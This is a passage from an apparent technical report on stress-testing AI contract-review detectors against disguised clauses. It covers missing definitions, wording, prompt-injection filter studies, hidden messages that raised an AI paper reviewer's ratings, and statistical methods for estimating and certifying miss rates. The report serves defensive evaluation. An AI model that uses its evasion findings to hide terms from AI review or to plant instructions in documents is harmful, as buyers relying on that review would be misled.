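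This result still covers only one clause type, and the test used a 2024 model on clauses that nobody had disguised. GPT-4o also received only the 100 clauses that keyword search had ranked highest, so a clause that shared few words with the request might never have reached it.

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) offers less encouraging evidence. It removed a clause from each of three real contracts, described a dispute that depended on the clause, and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers. Given only the contract's title, the models were still right 68% of the time. Much of their success therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually provide.

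Arbel and Hoffman also had the contracts rewritten to favour the opposite party, and accuracy fell to 60%. This figure is hard to interpret because they treat it as a sign both that the predictions followed the changed text and that the models were "excessively obstinate".

Their second experiment, on 119 recent contracts, gave clearer results. The same six models chose the right answer 93.6% of the time when the missing clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that rule. All six failed on the same five contracts, where the missing clauses all departed from normal practice. One of these clauses allowed a licensee to sublicense its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. The split between usual and unusual clauses is approximate because another language model sorted them.

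The experiment shows that models tend to predict the usual contract terms when a clause is missing, and this tendency might help a disguised clause escape detection. For example, a model may treat a list of shareholders as record-keeping and miss that an outdated list could end the licence. But unlike a model predicting a missing clause, a detector has the clause's actual words, which may well be enough to prevent this mistake.

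### Definitions the model does not see

A clause can look harmless if the software leaves out a definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give an example from a distribution agreement in CUAD. One clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", and a definition elsewhere limits that word to the names in an exhibit. They tested a model on whether the distributor must report the use of a similar name that is not in the exhibit. The model gave the wrong answer when it was given only the reporting clause and the right one when it was also given the definition.

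In retrieval experiments on CUAD, the passages the software selected included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time, so even a model that applies definitions perfectly would often have had to answer without it.

Researchers measured how much definitions help by asking GPT-5.6-terra 1,500 multiple-choice questions about defined terms in CUAD contracts, first without the definitions and then with them.

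| | Right with definition | Wrong with definition |
|---|---|---|
| Right without definition | 1,097 | 83 |
| Wrong without definition | 163 | 157 |

The definitions corrected about half of the 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. A changed answer therefore doesn't prove that the definition caused the change. As a control, the tester can add an irrelevant definition of the same length and see whether the answer still changes.

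Some of the remaining errors may come from the source files or the questions. A definition can refer to an exhibit that is missing from the file, and language models wrote most of the questions and answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions from across their datasets, most of them chosen because two models disagreed about the answer, and judged 14 invalid or impossible to answer from the source. On a separate set of 671 questions tied more closely to the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% when the model had the original definition.

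Repeating a question does not reliably reveal that a model lacks a definition. Wu and Xiao tested this with an invented vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. They then asked it each question ten more times. For 93 of the 229, it repeated its wrong answer every time, and a majority vote was still wrong for 142. A clause detector that misses a clause in all five runs may therefore lack a definition it needs, just as one whose results vary between runs may.

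The model's stated confidence was not much help either. On familiar words with a new meaning, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. The only test of confidence on contract questions used Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer. The score was less useful for picking out Jev's errors when the definition was missing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it rated 0.636 without a definition and 0.868 with an explanation of the term.

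DeepSeek's error rate was 44% on common words given a new meaning, compared with 25% on invented words and 15% on words used in their ordinary sense. A drafter who hides a right to terminate in the definition of "Term" would probably evade detection more often than one who invents a new expression, because "Term" looks as if it needs no explanation.

Even a strong model can misread a redefined term if it doesn't have the definition. GPT-6-astra, one of the newest models in these studies, got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong when it had no definition. With an explanation of each term, its error rate on the whole question set fell from 18.2% to 1.8%. In a separate test, it followed a new meaning stated in the prompt 99.8% of the time. For a model this good, accuracy on redefined terms depends mainly on whether the software gives it the definition.

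Ordinary tests of clause detectors may not reveal the problem. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to a clause extraction task based on CUAD, the score changed by at most 0.3 points out of 100. They suggest that extraction requires identifying the content of a clause, not deciding whether a particular case falls within a defined term. But if a definition contains the licensor's right to terminate, a system that fails to retrieve the definition can't extract that right. A vendor could therefore report a good CUAD score for a product that nearly always misses rights placed in definitions.

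### Surrounding text and style

A model may receive the whole clause and still miss it because of the surrounding text or the clause's unexpected style. The most detailed evidence comes from Heimann and colleagues' tests of eleven filters for planted instructions. A planted instruction addresses the software and usually gives nobody a right or duty, while a disguised clause creates a real right and contains no message to the software. The filters' error rates therefore don't apply to clause detectors, but the method of finding the cause of each miss does.

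Heimann and colleagues presented each instruction alone and then inside 60 contracts. One filter, PIGuard, flagged all four instructions written in the style of chatbot attacks when they stood alone, but only 54% of the contracts that contained one of them, excluding contracts it had flagged before the insertion. The surrounding text must explain most of those misses. PIGuard flagged only one of the other five instructions, which were written in the style of a contract or a drafting note, even when they stood alone, so the surrounding text can't be the main reason it missed the rest.

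Another experiment separated what an instruction asked for from how it was worded. The researchers built 504 sentences by combining different purposes, addressees, verbs, opening phrases and subjects. Some would have corrupted the review, while others only asked for an extra piece of accurate information. Eight filters scored these sentences low enough to leave room for an increase. Adding a stock opening phrase from chatbot attacks raised their average scores by 0.46 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rest of the sentence unchanged.

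The purpose of a sentence made much less difference to the filters. The best filter flagged harmful sentences 27.9 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and the next best only 13.6 points more often. The difference was 94.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8, two language models that had been told to consider both whom a text addresses and what it is meant to achieve.

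Some of the same filters also wrongly flagged ordinary contracts, which are full of firm instructions to the parties. One flagged 92.39% of 683 commercial contracts that contained no planted text, and two flagged every contract in CUAD. A few filters raised almost no false alarms, but mainly because they hardly flagged anything. One of these never flagged a clean contract and was no better than guessing at telling an attacked contract from its original.

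The language models did far better. Opus flagged none of the clean contracts and scored every attacked contract above its original. Haiku flagged 1.67% of the 683 commercial contracts and 5.00% of those in CUAD. Because Haiku is much cheaper, Heimann and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus checks only the passages Haiku flags. The cascade detected 90.0% of the attacks, flagged no clean contracts, and cost less than a sixth as much as Opus alone. It also did not flag harmless instructions to AI systems, which Haiku alone had flagged in 80.0% of cases.

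This arrangement would help a buyer less with disguised clauses. The second model receives only the passages the first has flagged, so it can remove false reports but can't recover a clause the first one missed. To reduce misses, the first model would have to flag many more passages, which would raise the cost.

A tester can separate style from purpose in clauses the same way. The tester writes the licensor's right to terminate once in plain English and once in heavy legal language, and the lawyers confirm that the two versions have the same effect. The tester then pairs each version with a harmless clause in the same style, such as a right to request a meeting after the company is sold. If the detector reports both clauses in legal language and neither in plain English, it is responding to style. If it reports both rights to terminate and neither harmless clause, something other than style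 is causing its misses.

### Wording that reassures

Three of the texts that Heimann and colleagues planted contained no instructions, only statements that lawyers had already reviewed the subject or that the relevant terms were in another document. The filters almost never caught them. The language models caught some, and Haiku did better than the more expensive Opus.

Robert Nogacki, the founder of Kancelaria Skarbiec, believes a contract can mislead a model with even less. In December 2025 he proposed the term "contractual steganography" for visible language that distorts an AI system's review without making a human reader suspicious. His examples include references to accepted market practice, a balanced allocation of risk, and a legal authority that has little to do with the clause. A lawyer skips such phrases as padding, but they may lead a model to treat the clause as normal.

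Nogacki calls this an untested hypothesis and supports it with studies of other tasks. According to his essay, Malhotra and Dawar gave models 100 decisions of the Supreme Court of India with legally irrelevant material added. A reference to authority changed the verdict in 37% of cases for Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4. In the most extreme result, language favourable to one side changed the verdict in every case. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's sensitivity to such language rose from 71% to 76%.

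Nogacki also reports a study by Devadiga and Lakshman, who used 180 questions in the style of bar exams and contract clauses. Models abandoned a correct answer 62.1% of the time when put under rhetorical pressure that had no legal basis. This is only limited evidence that a model would defer to a contract's drafter, because research on this kind of deference usually concerns the user who is talking to the model, and a drafter has no such conversation with the buyer's software. Nogacki acknowledges that he is only inferring that a model would also defer to the author of a document.

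Nogacki describes another experiment that is closer to his idea because the text was inside the document. Collu and colleagues hid messages in scientific papers that GPT-4o was reviewing. Direct commands had no measurable effect, but a message phrased as a preference for acceptance raised the average rating of 26 rejected papers from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10. Unlike the visible, ordinary phrases Nogacki has in mind, these messages were invisible to human readers and imitated the format of a chat system.

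*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a related method in which a language model rewrites the legal background to a question to make a wrong answer seem more plausible, without stating that the answer is right. The rewriting may change dates or the scope of a rule, so it can alter the law as well as the tone. A test of reassuring wording in contracts would have to rule out such changes.

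All of this evidence concerns judgments, such as who should win a case or how good a paper is. A clause detector answers a narrower question, whether the contract gives the licensor a certain right, and the text usually settles it, so reassuring words should have less influence. They could matter more in a product that reports only the clauses it rates as serious, because the model then has to judge each clause as well as find it. Ioannou and colleagues found that the older Gemini and Llama models they tested already tended to give neutral or positive answers when judging whether terms were fair.

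Nogacki also cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models compared two answers, one with a fake reference. Adding the reference to the worse answer changed GPT-4's preference in only 4% to 9% of cases when the answers differed clearly in quality, but in 40% when they were close. If contract review works the same way, reassuring language would have little effect on the detection of an obvious right to terminate but could change the decision on a mild duty to notify.

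To check whether reassuring wording causes misses, a tester could start with clauses that the detector found in their original wording. The tester prepares three versions of each clause, one unchanged, one with an added sentence describing the right as customary in the industry, and one with an added neutral sentence of the same length. The tester then asks the detector separately whether the clause is present and whether it is a serious risk. If the reassuring sentence causes more misses than the neutral one, the cause is its content and not just the added length. Lawyers also need to check the added sentences because, as Nogacki points out, a statement that both parties are experienced businesses can affect whether a court will enforce a clause.

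## Estimating how often a disguised clause will get through

A finished test produces counts, such as 19 misses among 54 clauses that a drafter has split in two. A buyer wants to know what will happen in contracts that nobody has tested. Before using the counts, the buyer needs to know which of three quantities they measure, because people call all three the "miss rate":

- The ordinary miss rate is the share of clauses that a detector misses in contracts as their drafters wrote them.
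- The average miss rate under rewording is the share it misses when a tester draws rewordings at random from a stated distribution, meaning a list of possible rewordings and how often each one comes up.
- The search success rate is the share of clauses for which a drafter finds at least one wording that the detector misses, within a stated number of attempts.

One detector might have an ordinary miss rate of 4%, an average miss rate under rewording of 35%, and a search success rate of 90% at 50 attempts. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 4%, but that figure is little help in estimating how often a hostile drafter will succeed.

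Research on neural networks separates the average from the worst case in the same way. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) contrasts the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution will fail with whether any failing input exists. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an average over small changes to a text, because a tester can estimate it by sampling and it describes typical behaviour. The worst case is always at least as bad as the average, and as a drafter tries more wordings, the result moves from the average towards the worst case.

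In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests to a chatbot 25 times, generally keeping the meaning. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, although nobody had designed them to get past the chatbot's safeguards. Refusing a request is a different task from finding a clause, but the result is a good reason not to judge a detector by one rewording per clause.

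A buyer's overall miss rate also depends on what share of drafters disguise their clauses. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, estimating how often a chatbot's users get past its safety rules, and makes the share of hostile users an explicit assumption. If 2% of drafters disguise their clauses, and the detector misses 35% of disguised clauses and 4% of the others, it misses 0.02 × 0.35 + 0.98 × 0.04, or 4.6%, of all clauses. If 20% of drafters do, it misses 10.2%. Nobody knows the real share, so the tester should report the miss rate for several possible shares.

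### Upper limits from a small test

The CUAD test set has 26 contracts with a change-of-control clause. If a detector found the clause in all 26, its true miss rate could still be well above zero. With a true miss rate of *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent clauses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clauses tested, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
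|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of clauses gives nearly the same answers. To halve the limit, a tester needs about twice as many clauses.

This limit is one-sided, which means it allows a 5% chance of error in one direction only. Many studies publish two-sided intervals, which split the 5% between both ends and so have a higher upper end. For example, Tekin's extractor made no false reports on the 19 test contracts without a governing-law clause. Tekin gives a two-sided upper limit of about 16.8% for the false-report rate, while the one-sided formula gives 14.6%. A reader who compares two detectors should check that their limits are both one-sided or both two-sided.

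Results with some misses are uncertain too. If a detector misses 19 of 54 clauses, the attack success rate is 35%, and the method Tekin used gives a 95% interval from about 24% to 49%. A second detector that missed 14 of 54 would look better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

All these calculations assume that the tested clauses are a random sample from the contracts the buyer cares about, so a test on 300 supply contracts gives no upper bound on the miss rate in leases.

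### Several rewordings of one contract

Sixty contracts with six disguises each give 360 disguised clauses, but these are not independent, because the six versions of each contract share the same parties, definitions and surrounding text. If the software assigns a contract to the wrong document type, it may miss all six.

Suppose a detector misses none of the 360 versions, six for each of 60 contracts. Treating the versions as independent would give an upper limit of 0.8% on the miss rate, but it is safer to count contracts. With no misses in any of the 60, the upper limit on the share of contracts with at least one miss is 4.9%. The average miss rate over the six versions can't be higher than that share, so it also has an upper limit of 4.9%.

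When there are some misses, the tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole contracts, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 60 contracts at random from the 60, returning each one before the next draw, so that some come up several times and others not at all.
2. Include all the rewordings of each drawn contract, with their results.
3. Calculate the attack success rate for this set.
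4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

To compare two kinds of disguise, the tester calculates the difference between them within each draw.

Tekin resampled the 102 CUAD test contracts in this way and got an interval of 78.8% to 85.5% around the extractor's recall of 82.2%. If the 2,643 marked passages had been independent, the interval would have been narrower, about 80.7% to 83.7%. The passages therefore carried roughly as much information as 500 independent ones.

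The bootstrap leaves out some sources of error, such as the choice of thresholds, which Tekin held fixed. It also fails when there are no misses, because every resampled set then has none either and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In that case, the tester should use the binomial limit based on the number of contracts.

### A drafter with many tries

As in the earlier example of 20 versions, the chance that at least one of *k* independent wordings escapes, each with a miss rate of *p*, is

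1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a miss rate of 1% and 50 tries, the chance that at least one disguised clause gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table uses the range of attempts that Przybyła and colleagues allowed in their attacks on misinformation filters.

| Miss rate per wording | 10 tries | 50 tries | 250 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

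A detector that misses none of 300 independent clauses has an upper limit of 1.0% on its miss rate, so the chance that a drafter with 50 tries gets a clause past it could still be as high as 39%. Ruling out a chance above 5% would take about 2,900 independent clauses without a miss, which is more than most buyers could pay lawyers to check.

Dependence between the tries can change this answer a great deal. Take three detectors that all miss 1% of wordings on average:

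- The first misses 1% of the wordings of every clause. Fifty tries succeed 39% of the time.
- The second misses 10% of the wordings of one clause in ten and never misses the rest. Fifty tries nearly always succeed on the vulnerable clauses, so the drafter succeeds about 10% of the time.
- The third misses every wording of one clause in a hundred and never misses the rest. Fifty tries succeed 1% of the time, no more often than one.

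So when some clauses are much easier to disguise than others, the formula for independent tries overestimates the risk. If each of 50 wordings has a 1% chance of escaping, a drafter who makes them as different as possible can raise the chance that at least one escapes somewhat above the formula's 39%, but never above 50 × 1%, or 50%.

These figures don't apply to a drafter who adapts each wording to the detector's output, so the test with 60 clauses has a second round. If valid wordings escape detection for 20 of the 54 clauses within 50 attempts, the search success rate is 37%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 50%. A more skilful drafter might succeed more often with the same number of attempts.

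Random variation between a language model's runs can inflate the search success rate. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when they took its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. A drafter who runs enough wordings through such a model will also see some misses by chance. If every wording has the same 1% chance of escaping, a wording that escaped in the drafter's test has a 1% chance of escaping again when the buyer runs the software. The search helps the drafter only if some wordings are harder to detect than others. The tester should therefore run each successful wording again and count it only if the detector still misses it.

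### Sampling contracts that the detector reported clean

A buyer can also estimate misses in its own data room without rewording any clauses. Say the detector finds no change-of-control clause in 2,000 contracts. Lawyers read a random sample of 300 of them in full and find a clause in two.

The estimated rate is 2/300, or 0.67%, which suggests about 13 missed clauses among the 2,000 contracts. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about 2.4%, or 48 contracts. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.1%, or 42 contracts.

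Recall may be poor even with a rate as low as 0.67%. If the detector correctly found clauses in 160 other contracts, the 13 missed contracts put its estimated recall at 160/173, or 92%. With 48 missed contracts, recall would be 160/208, or 77%.

The sample has to be random. If the lawyers choose contracts that look risky, they may find more clauses, but they can't scale the result up to the whole data room. The buyer can combine targeted and random review by reading the most valuable contracts in full and drawing the random sample from the rest.

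This method works better for ordinary misses than for disguised clauses, which may be so rare that the sample contains none. If five of the 2,000 contracts contain a disguised clause, there is a 44% chance that a sample of 300 will include none of those five.

The lawyers may also miss disguised clauses. A tired reader can overlook a clause that makes a licence depend on whether "Schedule 2 is out of date" as easily as a detector can. If the lawyers notice only a quarter of the disguised clauses they read, the estimate will be about four times too low. The upper limit will also be wrong, because the formula assumes that they find every disguised clause in the sample.

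To measure this error, the buyer can add contracts with known disguised clauses to the sample without telling the lawyers which ones they are. If the lawyers find 12 of 20 planted clauses, they probably overlook about 40% of clauses like these. Dividing the observed rate by 0.6 raises it from 0.67% to 1.1%. This correction is reliable only if the planted disguises are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

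### Multilevel splitting

Random sampling is inefficient when misses are very rare. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes on the order of 10 million random samples. Engineers who study structural failure have long used a more efficient method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

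If a detector reports clauses that score above 0.5, the tester wants to estimate the probability that a random rewording scores 0.5 or less.

1. Draw 1,000 rewordings from the stated distribution and score them. Suppose the lowest 100 score 0.80 or less. The probability of reaching this level is 0.1.
2. Discard the other 900, and copy the remaining 100 at random until there are 1,000 again.
3. Make many small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that raises the score above 0.80, and accept the others by a rule that keeps the copies in line with the original distribution. This produces a varied set of rewordings that all score 0.80 or less.
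4. Find the score that the lowest 100 of this new set reach, say 0.62. The probability of getting from 0.80 to 0.62 is again 0.1. Copy and change these 100 in the same way, now with 0.62 as the maximum.
5. Count how many of the latest 1,000 score 0.5 or less. If 200 do, the probability of this last stage is 0.2.

The estimated miss probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one rewording in 500. Random sampling would still be practical at that rate, but splitting saves far more samples when misses are rarer. For a probability of one in 100,000, Wang and colleagues estimate that splitting needs roughly 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for random sampling.

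Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. They used 500 safety properties for which exact methods had already determined whether any input could cause a violation. Violations were possible for 172 of the properties, and splitting found one for each. Random sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with 10 billion samples. Both methods correctly gave a probability of zero for the other 328 properties.

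The network had only six input variables, so each evaluation took very little computation. The settings allowed up to 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 inputs at every level, or up to 10 million evaluations per level. A tester could not practically run a large language model on whole contracts nearly that many times, and would have to use far fewer samples or a small detector.

Another difficulty is that a small random change to a clause can alter the parties' rights. One solution is to build rewordings from phrases that lawyers have approved. If a clause has eight parts and each part has ten interchangeable phrases, there are 100 million combinations. The tester can treat them all as equally likely and make a small change by replacing one phrase. The lawyers have to check that the phrases work together as well as separately, and they should read a sample of the combinations that the detector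 misses.

The method also needs a graded score, to show which of two detected clauses came closer to escaping. Trained classifiers and extractors produce one, but a commercial product may report only "found" or "not found". *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needed access only to a model's answers, because it studied behaviour measurable in those answers, such as excessive length. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate.

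The estimates differed substantially between prompt distributions, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use. Their program made prompts by turning random numbers into token sequences, which would not produce valid contract clauses. A tester could use the same sampling method but would need a different source of text.

Wang and colleagues add a guarantee that limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, even if the tester stops early. The guarantee doesn't protect against an estimate that is too low, which is the error that worries a buyer more.

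### Estimating rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two other approaches. The first is importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then gives each one less weight in the estimate.

Suppose only 1% of the rewordings in the stated distribution split the clause in two, and the detector often misses these. A random sample of 400 would include about four split clauses, so a tester could instead take 200 split clauses and 200 others. Suppose the detector misses 70 of the split clauses (35%) and two of the others (1%). Weighting these rates by how common each group is in the stated distribution gives an average miss rate of 0.01 × 0.35 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.3%. The unweighted rate, 72 out of 400, would be 18%.

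The second approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the failure rate without finding a failing input. It records the numbers inside the model while the model reads ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to those numbers, and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure. The better of Wu and Hilton's two versions splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 1,000 real records yield a million artificial ones.

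Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight distributions, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination. A simpler extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

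Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same test with a different scoring rule and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failing input, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros. Someone testing a real detector can't make that adjustment because they don't know the true probabilities.

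Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting on the model's internal numbers. It was usually more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A buyer who fears missed clauses would probably prefer a method that overestimates. However, all of these results come from very small models and single-token outputs, which are very different from a detector that reads a contract.

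Later work uses larger models but addresses a different question. Angell and colleagues altered five models to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered versions, and weighted the answers to estimate the original models' rates. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling but required the models' weights, which a commercial vendor is unlikely to provide. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. The method pauses the model partway through its answers and continues more often from those that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

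Both methods keep the prompt fixed and measure how much the answers vary. For a clause detector, they could estimate how often repeated runs miss the same clause in the same contract. To estimate the miss rate across different wordings, the tester would have to repeat them for each wording. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

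### Extrapolating from the worst results

A tester who has tried 1,000 wordings may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem for harmful answers. They estimated each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries.

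They first converted each probability *p* into a score,

*s* = −ln(−ln *p*).

For the riskiest queries, this score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One could apply the same calculation to a detector whose answers vary between runs. If the riskiest 1% of 1,000 wordings have a miss probability of at least 2%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 8%, the two scores are −1.36 and −0.93. Adding the difference of 0.44 to the second score gives −0.49, or a miss probability of about 20% for the worst of 10,000 wordings. Adding it again gives about 35% for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted a line through ten points, which is more reliable than using two as in this example.

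They tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

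Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This formula covers many tries, each with its own probability. The total risk can be high even when every individual probability is low, so a buyer with thousands of contracts can face a near certainty of missing at least one disguised clause.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast with their 7,725 rewrites, using 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split appears to have put rewrites of the same request in both parts, which probably made the forecast easier. In a contract test, all the rewordings of one contract should go into the same part, for the same reason that the bootstrap resamples whole contracts.

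Extrapolation requires a miss probability for each wording, so a tester has to run a language model many times on each one. Most trained extractors always give the same answer for a given wording, so the miss probability is either 0 or 1 and can't be used to extrapolate. The tester would have to use the distance between the extractor's score and its threshold instead, and nobody appears to have checked whether that distance follows the same pattern as miss probabilities.

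### When the drafter chooses another distribution

Every estimate above applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose splitting shows that a detector misses 0.2% of the 100 million combinations of approved phrases, or 200,000 wordings. A drafter who knows one of these wordings can use it in every contract, so the miss rate for that drafter may be close to 100%.

Researchers who study rare events acknowledge the problem. Webb and colleagues caution that their method may be unsuitable when there is "an explicit and effective adversary", because the failing inputs may be too rare for it to find. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and did not study users who adapt to the model's answers.

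A tester can reduce the problem by giving more weight to wordings that a hostile drafter would be likely to choose. Wu and Hilton suggest going further and using a distribution that gives every possible input at least a small probability. If each of the 100 million combinations is equally likely, a true miss probability below one in 100 million would mean that the detector misses none of them. A sampling estimate of zero does not establish this, because the sample may not include the combinations that the detector misses. Only a proof would cover every permitted rewording, and it would still leave out any phrase that the lawyers had not listed.

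## Proving that no permitted rewording changes the answer

A certificate is a proof that a detector gives the same answer for every permitted rewording of a clause. If *x* is the clause, *f* the detector and *S(x)* the set of permitted rewordings, the proof establishes that

*f(x′) = f(x)* for every *x′* in *S(x)*.

The proof covers only one clause and one version of the detector, so it lapses when the vendor retrains the model.

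A certified answer can still be wrong. For example, a detector that never reports anything could have all its answers certified, including its misses. Researchers therefore usually publish certified accuracy, the share of test texts for which the answer is both correct and provably stable.

A proof covers only the permitted rewordings, which may not include the ones people use to disguise terms. If the only permitted change is "buy" for "purchase", a proof is easy to obtain but gives a buyer almost no assurance. A failed proof is also weak evidence that a permitted rewording can change the answer, because most methods rely on cautious bounds and can't certify some clauses for which none does.

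If lawyers have approved only 200 versions of a clause, the tester can find out whether any of them changes the answer by running the detector on all 200, provided it always gives the same answer to the same text. A small classifier that reads 1,000 clauses a second could check the 100 million combinations of approved phrases from the earlier example in about 28 hours. But a clause in which 20 words have ten permitted forms each has 10²⁰ versions, which would take the same classifier about three billion years.

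### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain the model's score for every permitted version of a text, without running the model on each one. Two groups used it this way in 2019: Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10³¹ versions each.

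A neural network first turns every word into a list of numbers. For each replaceable word, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the listed synonyms at each position in the list. Suppose a toy detector reads "The Licensor may terminate this Agreement after a takeover" and reports a clause if the score is above 0. It gives each word two numbers and adds three times the first number minus the second to the score. Lawyers have approved two replacements for "terminate" and one for "takeover".

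| Word | First number | Second number | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| terminate | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| end | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| discontinue | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| takeover | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| acquisition | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The remaining words add −1.5, so the original sentence scores 2.5 + 1.8 − 1.5 = 2.8. For "terminate" and its replacements, the first number is between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.6. The second number lowers the score, so the worst case combines the lowest first number with the highest second, which gives 3 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. The worst case for "takeover" is 3 × 0.4 − 0.3, also 0.9. The score therefore can't fall below 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.3, and the detector reports the clause in all six versions.

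This bound is lower than any score the detector can give, because no word in the table has both 0.5 as its first number and 0.6 as its second. The lowest actual score is 1.0, for "end" and "acquisition". If the remaining words added −2.0 instead, the bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, although every version would still score at least 0.5.

A real network has several layers, and the method repeats this calculation in each. A unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Its output is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the high end, and highest when these are reversed. The output ranges become the inputs of the next layer. At the end, the method compares the lowest possible score for the original answer with the highest possible score for any other. Huang and colleagues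 needed only two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, regardless of how many versions there were.

Each layer makes the ranges wider than necessary because the method ignores which values can occur together. For an ordinary, fairly simple convolutional network, Jia and colleagues could certify correct answers for only 0.1% of film reviews. They then trained the network to keep its ranges narrow, which raised certified accuracy to 74.2%. A search for harmful substitutions lowered this network's accuracy only to 75.0%, so the certified figure was close to the true accuracy under substitution. However, the training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took more than three hours.

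Huang and colleagues also showed that surviving an attack does not prove that a classifier withstands every permitted change. They trained a classifier of film-review sentences on the output of an attack that introduces up to three typing errors. It was right 74.9% of the time under that attack, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of errors. A classifier trained for interval bounds scored 73.1% on both measures.

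Both groups worked with small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable interval bound for the 2018 language model BERT, because the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method also needs every version to have the same number of words, which rules out replacing "more than 50%" with "a majority".

Synonym lists also need care. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as one word, which would have made the model stable automatically. But when they followed the links from neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". For contracts, lawyers would have to approve the replacements allowed in each clause.

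### Hiding most of the words

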